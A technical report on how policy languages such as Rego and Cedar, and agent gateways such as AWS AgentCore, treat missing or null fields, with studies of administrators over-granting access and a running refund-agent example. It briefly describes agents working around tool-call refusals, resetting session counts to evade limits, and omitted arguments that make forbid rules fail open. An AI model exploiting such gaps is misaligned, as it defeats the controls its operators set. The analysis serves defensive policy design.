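According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, an expression that refers to an undefined value is itself undefined, even if it uses `!=`. The shop might write its prohibition like this:

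```rego
deny if input.account_status != "active"
```

If the status is missing, the comparison is undefined, so the rule doesn't fire. Most programmers would expect a missing value to be different from `"active"`. OPA's documentation has the same pattern in its example of the `if` keyword. That rule denies a request if its token is not `"secret"`, but it doesn't fire if the request has no token.

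The keyword `not` behaves differently. It succeeds if the expression after it is false or undefined, so, like AWS's `StringNotEquals`, it suits a prohibition better than a permission. The table shows whether each rule fires:

| Rule | `"active"` | `"frozen"` | `null` | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `deny if input.account_status != "active"` | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| `deny if not input.account_status == "active"` | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
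| `allow if input.account_status != "frozen"` | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| `allow if not input.account_status == "frozen"` | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Null is an ordinary value in Rego, so a program that sends `"account_status": null` can get a different decision from one that leaves the field out.

A missing field can also disable a prohibition when the field has nothing to do with the decision. OPA's documentation describes a rule that rejects users in the wrong location and builds an error message containing the username. If the rule builds the message with `sprintf` and the username is missing, the call is undefined and the rule produces no denial. OPA recommends a newer way of building messages that inserts a placeholder for the missing name and lets the rule continue.

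OPA also treats a result as undefined when a built-in function fails, for example because a token is malformed, and continues the evaluation. An optional strict mode stops the evaluation and reports the error instead, but it is not available when the policy is compiled to WebAssembly, a portable program format.

### Three ways to check a list

Suppose the agent can refund several accounts at once, and the shop wants to allow the call only if all of them are approved. Rego's `every` keyword expresses this directly:

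```rego
allow if {
    every r in input.recipients { r in data.approved }
}
```

If the list of recipients is empty, `every` is vacuously true and the policy rule allows the call. If the field is missing, the expression should be undefined under Rego's general rule, so the policy rule doesn't allow the call.

The author could instead look for an unapproved recipient and use `not` to check that there isn't one:

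```rego
unapproved if {
    some r in input.recipients
    not r in data.approved
}

allow if not unapproved
```

This version allows a missing list as well as an empty one. With no list to search, `unapproved` is undefined and `not unapproved` succeeds. Collecting the unapproved recipients into a set and checking that the set is empty gives the same result, because Rego returns an empty set when there is nothing to collect.

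OPA's documentation presents the choice among these three methods as a matter of preference. They are equivalent when `input.recipients` is present, but only the `every` version denies a call that omits it. Adding `count(input.recipients) > 0` to the `allow` rule makes all three deny calls where the list is empty or missing.

### What `default allow := false` repairs

Many Rego policies begin with `default allow := false`. Without it, `allow` is undefined when no rule allows the request. With it, `allow` is false, which gives the calling program a definite answer. Like any default decision, though, it can't correct a rule that wrongly allows the request:

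```rego
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool == "issue_refund"
    not deny
}

deny if input.account_status != "active"
```

When the agent asks for a refund and the status is missing, `deny` is undefined, so `not deny` succeeds. `allow` is then true, and OPA never uses its default value. Adding `default deny := false` would not help, because `not deny` also succeeds when `deny` is false.

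The shop can fix the policy by giving the missing status a value of its own:

```rego
default status := "unknown"
status := input.account_status

deny if status != "active"
```

A missing status now becomes `"unknown"`, which is not `"active"`, so the prohibition applies. If the default were `"active"`, every account with a missing status would count as in good standing.

A default on a function does not give the same protection. An author might write a function called `risky` that returns false for active accounts and true by default, then deny the request if `risky(input.account_status)` is true. If the account is frozen, the function returns its default and the rule denies the request. If the status is missing, the argument is undefined, so OPA never calls the function and the rule doesn't deny the request.

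### What the calling program must check

OPA returns a decision but doesn't enforce it. *Open Policy Agent Language Introduction*, by Hinrichs and Sandall, describes how a program sends the request to an address that contains the policy's name, and OPA replies with the decision in a field called `result`. If the decision is undefined, the reply still has the normal success code, but `result` is missing.

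The calling program therefore needs an omission default of its own. In Python, these two lines treat a missing result in opposite ways:

```python
if reply.get("result") is False: refuse()       # fails open
if reply.get("result") is not True: refuse()    # fails closed
```

The check that fails closed corresponds to XACML's deny-biased enforcement point. It is necessary even if the policy contains `default allow := false`, because that line has no effect if OPA hasn't loaded the policy or the program misspells the policy's name. The program must also refuse the action if OPA returns an error or doesn't reply, unless it has another safe way to proceed, such as asking a person.

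Some policies return a list of objections instead of true or false, and the calling program allows the action if the list is empty. The program must distinguish an empty list from a missing one. An empty list means that OPA evaluated the policy and found no objections. If `result` is missing, OPA may not have found the policy, but a program that reads the reply with `reply.get("result", [])` allows the action in both cases.

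## How administrators read and repair access rules

Most of the systems described so far document what a missing field means, but this only helps people who know what the documentation says. Researchers have watched people edit conflicting rules and fix policies that block somebody by mistake. These experiments used file servers, web servers and databases, not firewalls or policies for IAM, Kubernetes, Rego or Cedar, and they didn't ask participants what a missing, empty or null field permits. We can therefore only infer how well people predict omission defaults from how they handled other defaults. The closest evidence comes from participants who fixed a problem by deleting a restriction.

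### When two rules disagree

A policy author may have to predict a default even when every field is filled in. Suppose Jana belongs to two groups, and one rule lets the first group edit a file while another denies the second group access to it. The policy engine resolves the conflict with a default that usually isn't stated in the policy.

Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2011), in *More than skin deep*, tested how much this choice affects accuracy. Their technical report, *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability* (2009), describes the study in detail. The 54 participants were science, engineering and mathematics students who used computers every day but had never been system administrators. Each played a teaching assistant managing a music department's file server, with about 500 users and groups and 500 files and folders.

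The experiment compared two ways of settling conflicts. In Windows, a denial wins if two rules cover the same file but name different users or groups. If the rules cover different levels of the folder tree, the one for the more specific file or folder wins. In the researchers' alternative, the more specific rule wins, whether it is more specific about the person or the file. If specificity doesn't settle the conflict, the denial wins.

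One group of 18 used the standard Windows screens. Another 18 used the Windows method with a colored grid that showed who could open each file, and the remaining 18 used the grid with the alternative method. The experimenter told everyone that a person's actual permissions could differ from the individual rules, but did not explain how the system resolved conflicts. The table shows the share of participants who completed each task correctly:

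| Task | Windows screens, Windows method | Grid, Windows method | Grid, specific rule wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a user's own access after adding the user to a blocked group | 0% | 6% | 56% |
| Make a group's block override a user's own access | 78% | 88% | 50% |
| Keep a user out of every file in a folder | 0% | 39% | 94% |
| The reverse of the folder task, with access as the goal | 39% | 83% | 61% |
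| Give Jana access to a file that one of her groups can't use | 44% | 11% | 89% |
| The same problem with another user and other files | 39% | 22% | 72% |
| All six tasks | 33% | 42% | 70% |

In the Jana task, many people using the Windows screens added a rule that allowed her to edit the file and assumed they were done. The group's denial still applied, and the display of her effective permissions was three clicks away. The grid clearly showed that she was still blocked, but only 11% of the people who used it with the Windows method solved the task. They had to change the group's rule or membership without making unnecessary changes, which the researchers counted as errors. Showing people the effective policy therefore isn't enough if the policy language makes the policy hard to correct. In IAM and Cedar, any matching denial also overrides an allow, so making an exception for one person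 is just as awkward.

The folder task is closer to the problem of omissions. One rule denied Lance, a departing assistant, access to an administrative folder, but another let a group he still belonged to open the grade sheet inside it. In Windows, the file's rule took precedence, so someone who read only the folder's rule would have thought Lance was blocked. None of the 18 people using the standard screens completed the task.

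In most of the tasks where one method gave the right result by default, the people using that method did best. Omission defaults probably have a similar effect, so policy authors get the right policy when the default happens to match their intention but often fail to correct it when it doesn't. The size of the effect in practice is uncertain because Reeder and colleagues chose tasks that produced conflicts and had no data on how often administrators face such conflicts. The experiment also doesn't test Wool's suggestion that complex rule sets cause errors, since all three groups worked on the same tasks.

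### Settings that software changes or ignores

Even a careful reader can misjudge a policy if the software doesn't apply what the file contains. In *Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2013) describe a tool that infers from a program's source code which values its settings accept, then enters an invalid value and runs the program's own tests. They tried it on a commercial storage system and six open-source servers, including the Apache web server and the MySQL database.

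The study found 743 cases in which a program reacted badly to a faulty setting and did not identify the fault. The program silently changed the value in 378 of these cases and silently ignored the setting in another 221, together about 81% of the total. Only 26 cases involved a crash or a program that stopped responding, which an administrator would be much more likely to notice.

Squid, a program that relays and stores web traffic, treated an on/off setting as "off" unless its value was exactly "on". An administrator who wrote "yes" or "enable" therefore turned the setting off. If the shop's policy engine worked this way, the line `require_approval: yes` would let the agent issue refunds without approval.

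A valid setting can also have no effect because of another setting. The file server VSFTP has an option that controls the privileges of certain users, but it ignores the option when running as a single process and doesn't log that it has done so. As when Kubernetes drops a misspelled field, the restriction is in the file but not in the effective policy.

When the paper appeared, developers had confirmed or fixed 317 of the silent changes but only four of the ignored settings. Many of the silent changes shared a cause, so one correction could fix several. Squid's developers, for example, improved the code that reads its configuration. The results show that a program can start and pass its tests with a setting it has changed or ignored. They don't measure how often administrators make such mistakes in access rules, because the researchers entered the faults themselves and many of the settings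 control things like file sizes.

### Why nobody complains about too much access

Saltzer and Schroeder observed that people complain about wrongful refusals but may not notice wrongful access. The complaints a shop receives are therefore about requests that it intends to allow but its effective policy refuses. Requests that the policy allows against the shop's intent rarely lead to complaints, because the person or agent with the extra access can still work normally.

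Suppose somebody forgets the `recipients` field in the refund policy. If a missing list means no one, every refund fails, and a customer or employee may complain within minutes. If it means everyone, legitimate refunds still go through, and a test with one would pass. The shop may not discover the mistake until it finds a payment to a stranger in its accounts.

*A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (Shen, 2023) reports that the bank Capital One discovered a breach affecting more than 100 million people four months after the mistake that made it possible.

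Every justified complaint gives an administrator a reason to enlarge E, but everyday use rarely provides a reason to shrink it. If administrators revise a policy only after complaints, it will therefore tend to become more permissive over time, even if each change seems reasonable.

Automated tools can have the same bias. Bauer, Garriss and Reiter (2011) used data from a working access-control system to predict which permissions people would need. Their method could have avoided 43% of the delays that occur when someone requests access before having permission, and it correctly predicted 58% of the intended policy. Shen notes that a similar method, which learns rules from access logs, finds only legitimate access that a system wrongly blocks. A log of past access doesn't show excessive permissions that nobody has used.

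### Who knows what the policy should say

To find excess access, somebody usually has to compare the policy with what the organization intended. *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2009) examines how organizations do this, based on interviews with 13 administrators at two universities and three nonprofit organizations. Most managed access to buildings and rooms, and the others managed file systems.

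The interviews showed a split between the people who decide the policy and those who enter it into the system. The deciders often can't see the actual settings, and the people who edit the settings may not know what they are supposed to achieve. If the shop divides the work this way, the person editing the refund policy can't tell whether a missing `recipients` field is deliberate, and the manager who knows that refunds should go to only two accounts may never see the file.

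Six administrators said nobody had told them about staff changes that should have led to a policy change. The paper mentions a much more serious case at the French bank Société Générale, where a trader had kept access rights from an earlier job monitoring trades. The bank reported a trading loss of $7.2 billion in 2008.

One administrator tried to find such problems by sending the decision-makers a monthly list of everyone with access. Two other interviewees regularly received similar lists but checked them only once or twice a year, and sometimes found people who shouldn't have had access. At one university, decision-makers also emailed an administrator a few times a year after seeing somebody unexpected in a room. They could report this excess access only because they could see who was in the room. A refund to the wrong account would be harder to notice because it looks much like any other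 refund.

Eleven of the 13 administrators shared their work with at least one other person who could change the same policy. One administrator relied on memory to track how the different systems worked together, and said this was the organization's most complete record. The interviews show that a policy is difficult to review if nobody has recorded why it permits what it does. They can't establish how common these problems are, because there were only 13 and the researchers recruited people they already knew.

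### Repairs that grant too much

When somebody complains about being blocked, an administrator has to find the cause and decide how much access to add. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) found that administrators often used trial and error and granted too much access. It argues that a major reason was too little information from the software about the refusal. The study used posts from online forums and mailing lists, and in 38.1% of the cases the repair created a security problem. That rate may not apply to everyday repairs, since people are more likely to ask for help with difficult problems.

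Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023), in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, tested whether better log messages would help. They gave 32 professionals six real access problems each, three on the VSFTP file server and three on the PostgreSQL database. Half saw the ordinary log messages, and the other half saw messages with more detail, such as the setting or privilege that had caused the refusal. Everyone had up to 30 minutes per problem.

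The group with ordinary messages made 27 insecure repairs in 96 attempts, or about 28%. The other group made one. The 27 repairs were:

| Repair | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grant every privilege on a database table, schema or set of functions | 18 | The user could do more than the task required, in some cases including deleting data |
| Grant one privilege on every table or function in a schema | 2 | The user could change unrelated tables or run unrelated functions |
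| Delete the setting for individual users' configurations | 4 | Those users' configurations no longer applied |
| Delete the setting that limited who could log in | 2 | Every user could log in |
| Let every user on the machine change a configuration file | 1 | Any of them could alter it |

Six of the seven insecure repairs on the file server came from deleting a setting. Two of those deletions turned a list of permitted users into access for everyone, which is the most direct evidence about omissions in any of these experiments. An administrator could make the same mistake with the refund policy by deleting `recipients` to get one blocked refund through. The experiment doesn't show whether the participants expected the deletion to let everyone in or didn't consider its effect on other users.

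On the database, half of the group with ordinary messages granted every privilege on a table when the user needed only `REFERENCES`. The log showed that permission was denied but not which privilege was missing. Some participants tried more familiar privileges first, then granted everything when those didn't work. Later, people who had made this kind of repair said they would have granted only the necessary privilege if they had seen the better message.

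Many programs provide even less information. Shen and colleagues examined five widely used servers and found that, under the default settings, between 14% and 65% of the places where the code refuses access log nothing. An administrator may learn from a complaint that something is wrong but have no clue to the cause. For the refund agent, a message that `acct-950` is not in the `recipients` list would point the administrator to adding that account. With only "permission denied", the administrator has little reason to do that rather than remove the list.

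The same researchers tested a different kind of help in *Multiview* (2023), a tool that tries changes to a configuration and reports which ones would solve the problem and what else they would allow. Eleven professionals and nine graduate students each worked on five problems, with the tool's report for some and without it for others. They could search the web, as they would at work. A security expert judged 44% of the repairs made without the report to be insecure, compared with 2% of those made with it.

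In one problem, a student volunteer needed to see this year's graduate applications, and seven of the ten people without the report made an insecure repair. Four of them added the volunteer to the group of admissions officers, which also gave the volunteer access to financial records. In another problem, three participants copied a command from a forum that gave every user on the machine permission to pass through a series of folders, even though the log message had correctly identified the missing permission.

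*Multiview* also shows why omissions are hard to diagnose. It tests changes to the rules it finds in a configuration, so it can't identify an unwritten default value as the cause of a refusal. An administrator searching the file for the responsible line has the same difficulty.

Shen and colleagues were testing tools they had built, and the participants worked on servers set up for the experiment. Administrators might make fewer mistakes on a system they know well, or more when they are busy. The broad repairs are still good evidence that people often stop once the complaint is resolved, even if the new permission is much wider than necessary.

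### From administrators to developers of agents

The people who configure AI agents are often software developers rather than administrators. The results for vague error messages and badly matched defaults probably apply to developers too, although the exact error rates may not. Not all the participants in these studies were trained administrators, and greater expertise wouldn't necessarily prevent these mistakes, since the professionals in the logging experiment made many insecure repairs after spending 30 minutes with a guide to each server.

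A developer who builds the refund agent and writes its policy has the advantage of knowing what both are meant to do, and the same person decides what the policy should allow and edits it. This advantage disappears when a company's security team writes the policy, or when a developer copies one from another project.

Another difference makes mistakes more likely. A developer's main aim is usually to get the agent working, and the policy is secondary, whereas participants in the experiments knew that permissions were their main task. It is hard to study how much attention people pay to security while they are doing something else. Vaniea, Bauer and colleagues tried in four studies, and they report in *Studying Access-control Usability in the Lab* that problems with the experimental method affected the results of all four.

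Agents can also trigger more refusals than a person would, because they make many tool calls and may try actions the developer didn't expect. If the developer widens the policy after each refusal, it could become too permissive within an afternoon. But if the agent works around a refusal, as agents often did in the simulated customer service trials, the refusal may draw no complaints.

Some systems ask a person to approve individual tool calls, which can lead to approval fatigue, where people get so many requests that they start approving them without reading them. These studies did not measure approval fatigue or observe developers setting permissions for agents. The nearest evidence is the two interviewees who received regular access lists but checked them only once or twice a year. One participant in the *Multiview* experiment also made an insecure repair after ignoring the part of the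 report that described its effects. Both examples suggest that giving people more to review doesn't ensure they review it, but neither involves frequent short requests that interrupt work.

An approval prompt also resembles an access-denied problem, because the agent can't continue until somebody responds. If the prompt offers to approve every future call to `issue_refund`, accepting is like granting all privileges on a database table. It ends the interruptions but also removes the check on who receives the money. When a field is missing, sending calls to a person is therefore safer than allowing them, but only if the requests are rare and clear enough to judge.

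Researchers could test directly how developers read omissions by showing them four versions of the refund policy, with `recipients` filled in, empty, null or missing, and asking which accounts the agent can pay. They should also ask how confident each developer is, because one who is confident but wrong is probably less likely to look up the default than one who is unsure.

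## Cedar and AgentCore when a forbid rule cannot be evaluated

Cedar is AWS's open-source policy language. Reading a missing attribute gives an undefined value in Rego but raises an error in Cedar. The engine then skips the whole policy and decides from the others. This is dangerous if the skipped policy is a prohibition, because another policy may allow the request it was meant to block. AWS now uses Cedar to check AI agents' tool calls, where a language model generates the arguments and can leave some out.

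### How Cedar combines policies

A Cedar policy begins with `permit` or `forbid`. Its scope sets which principals (whoever makes the request), actions and resources it covers, and optional `when` and `unless` clauses add conditions. The application that asks for a decision can also supply a record called `context`, with facts such as the caller's IP address.

The security guide for Cedar gives three rules. Cedar denies a request unless some `permit` evaluates to true. A `forbid` that evaluates to true overrides every `permit`. If a policy raises an error, Cedar ignores it. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, write the algorithm in terms of the policies that evaluate to true. If S is the set of those policies, the decision is

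Allow if permits(S) ≠ ∅ and forbids(S) = ∅, otherwise Deny

Cedar ignores a policy that raises an error, because the policy did not evaluate to true. Ignoring a `permit` can only remove a reason to allow the request, so an error in a `permit` fails closed. An error in a `forbid` fails open whenever some `permit` matches, because ignoring the `forbid` can only remove a reason to deny the request.

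Cutler and colleagues proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that Cedar denies a request if any `forbid` evaluates to true. The proof doesn't cover a `forbid` that raises an error, but tests in Cedar's source code do. In one test, one policy permits everything and another forbids everything when `context.bad` equals 2. The request's `context` is empty, so the `forbid` raises an error, and the expected decision is Allow.

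### The admin endpoint that stayed open

One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), a blog post about mistakes in Cedar policies, gives this example (comments added):

```cedar
// Rule 1: every endpoint
permit(principal, action == Action::"Connect", resource);

// Rule 2: the admin endpoint
forbid(
    principal,
    action == Action::"Connect",
    resource == Endpoint::"AdminEndpoint"
)
// Exception for the admin network
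unless { context.viaAdminNetwork == true };
```

The author wants to let anyone connect to any endpoint except `AdminEndpoint`, which only callers on the admin network should reach. The application sets `viaAdminNetwork` to true for those callers. For everyone else, it omits the key instead of setting it to false.

Suppose somebody outside the admin network asks to connect to `AdminEndpoint`. The request falls within the scope of both policies. The `permit` has no conditions, so it is true. To evaluate the `forbid`, Cedar tries to read `context.viaAdminNetwork`, finds no such key and raises an error. It then skips the `forbid`. This leaves one `permit` and no `forbid` in S, so Cedar returns Allow.

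The table shows the decision for each value of the key, before and after a repair that tests whether the key exists:

| `viaAdminNetwork` | Original `forbid` | Original decision | Decision after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| `true` | False | Allow | Allow |
| `false` | True | Deny | Deny |
| `"false"`, as text | True | Deny | Deny |
| Missing | Error, so Cedar skips it | Allow | Deny |

The text value is safe because Cedar's `==` returns false for values of different types. Only a missing key causes the wrong result, but this application never sends `false`, so the `forbid` never blocks anyone. A developer who tests the policy by setting the key to `false` would see a correct denial.

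In Tschantz and Krishnamurthi's terms, Cedar is not a safe language, because here the incomplete request gets access that the complete one would not.

### Testing for the key

The repair uses the `has` operator:

```cedar
unless {
    context has viaAdminNetwork &&
    context.viaAdminNetwork == true
}
```

If the key is missing, `has` returns false. Cedar then skips the right side of `&&`, so it never reads the key and no error occurs. The `unless` clause is false, so the `forbid` applies and Cedar denies the connection.

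The corrected `forbid` in the blog post also drops the original scope, leaving `forbid(principal, action, resource)`. A scope without constraints covers everything, so this version blocks every action on every endpoint for callers outside the admin network. Omitting the constraints from a `permit` would allow everything.

`has` prevents the error, but it doesn't guarantee a denial. Suppose the shop wants to block refunds to frozen accounts and writes one of these conditions in a `forbid`:

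```cedar
when { context has account_status &&
       context.account_status == "frozen" }
```

```cedar
unless { context has account_status &&
         context.account_status == "active" }
```

If the status is missing, the `when` condition is false, so the `forbid` doesn't apply and a broad `permit` allows the refund. The `unless` condition is also false, but that makes the `forbid` apply. Both versions use `has` correctly, so neither raises an error. This arguably makes the `when` version harder to debug than a policy with no `has` guard, for which Cedar would report an error.

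An application can also check for errors itself. Cedar returns its decision with the names of any policies that failed to evaluate, and One Cloud Please suggests that developers consider overriding an Allow when there are errors. Overriding every such Allow would also block requests where only an irrelevant `permit` failed. The application could avoid this by overriding an Allow only when a `forbid` failed.

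### What schema validation catches

Cedar can check policies before anyone uses them. The developer writes a schema that lists the attributes each kind of request can have and marks each as required or optional. If the schema marks `viaAdminNetwork` as optional, the validator rejects the original `forbid` because the rule reads the attribute without first testing that it exists.

Validation can also find a faulty `permit` that works most of the time. In another example from One Cloud Please, a policy allows logins from the primary site, or from an emergency account anywhere, but the attribute that identifies the emergency account is misspelled. At the primary site, the first half of the condition is true, so Cedar never reads the misspelled half. When the primary site is down and somebody needs the emergency account, Cedar reads the misspelled attribute, raises an error and refuses the login.

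But validation is a separate step that Cedar doesn't repeat when it evaluates a request. If the schema marks `viaAdminNetwork` as required, the validator accepts the unguarded `forbid` on the assumption that the application will always send the key. If the application then leaves it out, Cedar skips the `forbid` as before. Developers can have Cedar check requests against the schema too, but this is optional, according to Cedar's validation documentation. According to the same documentation, changing the schema can cause policies that passed validation to raise errors.

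Some errors can occur even when the policy and the request both match the schema. A policy may read an attribute of a user or resource that the application didn't include in its data, or a sum may overflow because it doesn't fit in 64 bits. Suppose a `forbid` blocks refunds where `context.amount + context.fee > 1000`. If an agent asked for a refund of 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 dollars with a fee of 1 dollar, the sum would overflow and Cedar would skip the `forbid`. The payment system would presumably reject a refund that large, but comparing each number with a limit separately avoids the overflow.

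Only a policy's conditions can raise an error, because Cedar guarantees that the tests in its scope never do. A `forbid` with no conditions can therefore always be evaluated.

### Why Cedar skips errors

Cedar raises an error when a policy reads an attribute of something that doesn't exist because its designers didn't want a null value. Cutler and colleagues explain that it is unclear what such a read should return, and that they considered null but decided not to repeat the "billion dollar mistake", a common nickname for the invention of null references. This doesn't explain why Cedar then skips the policy. A comment in the source code says that the developers debated other ways to handle errors, but doesn't give the arguments.

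Skipping errors fits two of Cedar's other design choices. Cedar evaluates each policy independently, so one person's faulty policy can't disable somebody else's. In the photo-sharing service described in AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe*, users create `permit` policies whenever they share an album. If any error led to a denial, one faulty `permit` could block photos that other policies correctly share. Cedar's designers also expect developers to validate policies first, which should make errors rare.

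These reasons are much stronger for a `permit` than for a `forbid`. A true `forbid` overrides every `permit`, so its author can already block access that other people have granted. The damage from a faulty `forbid` would also be limited, since Cedar would deny only requests within that policy's scope. AWS's design post describes `forbid` policies as guardrails against mistakes in other policies. Skipping one removes that protection when the engine can't determine whether the request is dangerous.

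Cedar skips policies that raise errors, which makes the language harder to tighten. In 2023 its designers considered banning spaces and comments inside the names of users and resources, where they had caused bugs. According to a proposal in Cedar's design archive, they rejected a ban within policies because an existing `forbid` with a stray space would start to raise errors, Cedar would skip it, and "the system could fail open". They called this risk too great and banned the spaces only where applications handle names outside a policy.

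### Tool calls in AgentCore

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the March 3 release of a service that applies these rules to agents. AgentCore is AWS's platform for running agents. Its gateway sits between agents and their tools, and a policy engine attached to the gateway checks each call before the tool receives it.

AWS generates the schema automatically from the gateway's list of tools. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, each tool becomes an action and its parameters become fields of `context.input`. Text becomes a `String`, a whole number a `Long`, a true/false value a `Bool`, and any other number a `Decimal`. The shop's refund policy might look like this, with the gateway's identifier shortened:

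```cedar
permit(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"..."
) when {
  context.input.amount <= 1000 &&
  ["acct-104", "acct-221"].contains(context.input.recipient)
};
```

If the agent omits the recipient, the condition raises an error, Cedar skips the `permit`, and the gateway refuses the call. But the agent can refund any account if the policy's author omits the line about recipients. An empty list would permit nobody, but Cedar's default strict validation rejects one in a policy because it can't determine the type of the elements. An administrator who removes the last account from the list should therefore get an error.

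The shop could instead permit all refunds and add a `forbid` for unapproved recipients:

```cedar
forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"..."
) unless {
  ["acct-104", "acct-221"].contains(context.input.recipient)
};
```

If a call has no recipient, the `forbid` now cannot be evaluated, so Cedar ignores it and the broad `permit` allows the refund. The tool could then pay a stored account that nobody approved.

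Putting `context.input has recipient &&` before the comparison fixes this. AWS's *Common policy patterns* uses the same test in a `permit` that allows an order only if the call includes a shipping address. If the tool's description marks the recipient as optional, validation should require the test. If it marks the recipient as required, a `forbid` without the test can pass validation, but it is safe only if something rejects incomplete calls before the policy is evaluated. AWS's schema page doesn't specify whether the gateway rejects them.

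AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* includes one policy that permits refunds under 500 dollars and another that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. The `forbid` policy reads `context.input.orderDate` without first checking that it exists, and the post doesn't show whether the tool requires a date. If it doesn't, a call could avoid the 90-day limit by omitting the date.

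An empty value can also bypass a restriction. The same post has a `permit` for bulk discounts `unless` the list of product types contains limited editions or seasonal specials. If the list is missing, the `permit` fails and the gateway refuses the discount, but if the list is empty, the agent can give the discount because the list contains no excluded products. According to the post, the model supplies the product types but can't change the customer's tier, which comes from a signed token. A shop that wants to enforce this rule should look up the products itself.

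### Missing engines and policies that only log

An engine with no policies denies everything, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*. Deleting the last policy therefore closes the gateway.

The default denial comes from the engine, though. In explaining why it chose Cedar, AWS describes the gateway as blocking everything by default once somebody associates a policy with it. This implies that a gateway with no engine attached passes calls on without policy checks, subject to its login and other permission requirements. Detaching the engine would therefore let those calls through, while deleting all its policies would block them. Kubernetes network policies work similarly, since a pod accepts all traffic until a policy selects it.

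AWS also checks policies when somebody creates them or attaches them to a gateway. A solver looks for policies that allow or deny everything, conditions that can never be true, and policies that conflict. If an administrator creates a policy with the validation mode `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS`, AWS rejects it if the checks find a problem. These checks wouldn't necessarily catch a guarded `forbid` that ignores a missing account status, because that policy blocks some requests and is consistent.

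Comparing two versions of a policy can also show whether a change has made it more permissive. In AWS's example, an administrator adds a condition that limits the exception for limited editions to orders of more than 200. The new version allows an order of 73 limited-edition items that the old one refused, even though the added condition looks stricter. The analysis reports the new version as more permissive. The shop could use the same tool to check whether adding a `has` test to a `forbid` has weakened it.

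In `ENFORCE` mode the gateway blocks calls that the policies deny, while in `LOG_ONLY` mode it only records the decisions. Starting in `LOG_ONLY` mode helps administrators find mistaken refusals before they disrupt customers, but even a correct policy blocks no calls until someone switches the gateway to `ENFORCE`.

### Dogwood and missing history

AWS now documents AgentCore policies in Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar. Every valid Cedar policy is also valid in Dogwood. Dogwood adds conditions on scores from content filters, such as the likelihood that a prompt is an attack, and temporal conditions, which depend on what the agent did earlier in the session. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes the temporal conditions as the difference from Cedar. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, Dogwood still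 denies requests by default and lets `forbid` rules override `permit` rules, as Cedar does.

AWS's authoring guide doesn't say what Dogwood does when a `forbid` raises an error. It does say that existing Cedar policies will keep working unchanged, so Dogwood probably skips a failing `forbid` as Cedar does. It is harder to guess what happens when a content filter returns no score, because plain Cedar has no equivalent. An administrator could test how Dogwood handles an ordinary error by writing a `forbid` whose arithmetic overflows and calling a harmless tool.

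Temporal conditions introduce another kind of omission, an event missing from the history. One policy might permit a refund only if a manager approved it within the last hour, and another might forbid refunds after the agent has made five. If the history is empty, the first policy blocks the refund because there is no approval, while the second allows it because the count is zero.

The caller chooses the session ID, and AWS warns that a new session starts a new count. An agent that can open sessions freely could avoid the limit of five. Adding or changing a temporal policy also ends the sessions in progress, and their replacements start with no history, so even an edit unrelated to the limit resets the count for everyone. A condition can cover at most the previous 24 hours, even in an uninterrupted session.

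A gateway whose engine contains any temporal policy rejects a request with a validation error if the session ID is missing or empty. But temporal policies don't control requests from a gateway to agents running in a different AWS account or region. If the gateway's role lacks a particular permission, AWS says enforcement "fails" but doesn't specify whether the gateway then allows or refuses calls.

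### Products that deny when a prohibition fails

Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has its own Cedar check on tool calls, described as fail-closed. When a check throws an error, the toolkit stops the call by default, but developers can choose to deny it or let it proceed instead. These settings would not necessarily catch a failing `forbid`, because Cedar handles that error internally and returns an ordinary Allow. To catch it, the check would also have to read Cedar's list of errors.

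Two other products treat prohibitions differently from permissions. Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies* describes an agent management platform that uses Cedar but denies a request when a `forbid` rule raises an error. SecureAuth's *Access Policies* describes a gateway for agents' tool calls that checks rules in order and applies the first match. The gateway uses CEL, an expression language from Google, for its conditions.

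| Situation | Cedar | Redpanda | SecureAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permission raises an error | Skips it | Grants nothing from it | Skips it and checks the next rule |
| A prohibition raises an error | Skips it | Denies the request | Denies the request |
| No rule matches | Denies | Denies | Denies |

SecureAuth's default denial can be misleading because every new organization starts with a rule that allows everything. Suppose the shop adds a rule that allows refunds only to its two approved accounts. If a call has no recipient, the condition raises an error, and the gateway skips that rule, reaches the one that allows everything, and lets the refund through. To prevent this, the shop has to delete the rule that allows everything or put a denial above it.

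One of SecureAuth's sample conditions protects the main branch of a code repository by accepting a call if the branch argument is missing or names a different branch. In an allow rule, this is safe only if the tool doesn't default to the main branch. If the caller's IP address is missing, SecureAuth's range test returns false instead of raising an error. A rule that denies callers outside the office network therefore blocks a caller with no known address, but a rule that denies callers from a list of hostile networks does not.

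Redpanda's approach would have prevented the admin endpoint mistake. Its documentation describes a similar case, a `forbid` rule that applies unless the caller's IP address is in an approved range. If Redpanda can't determine the address, the condition fails and the platform denies the request. Standard Cedar would skip the `forbid`. Redpanda's error message names the policy, so an administrator can find the cause.

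When an error in a `forbid` rule blocks access, a carelessly written rule can block far too much. If an administrator forbids access to agents tagged as confidential but forgets to test whether the tag exists, the policy raises an error for every untagged agent and blocks access to them all. Redpanda's validator rejects such a policy when somebody tries to save it. But it doesn't recheck older policies after a schema change or when somebody edits only a policy's name or description, so some faulty policies can remain.

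When validating policies, Redpanda also requires a `permit` that covers a group of actions to name a resource type, because the group could later grow to include new types and silently widen the permission. It doesn't require this of a `forbid`, because new types would only make the rule block more.

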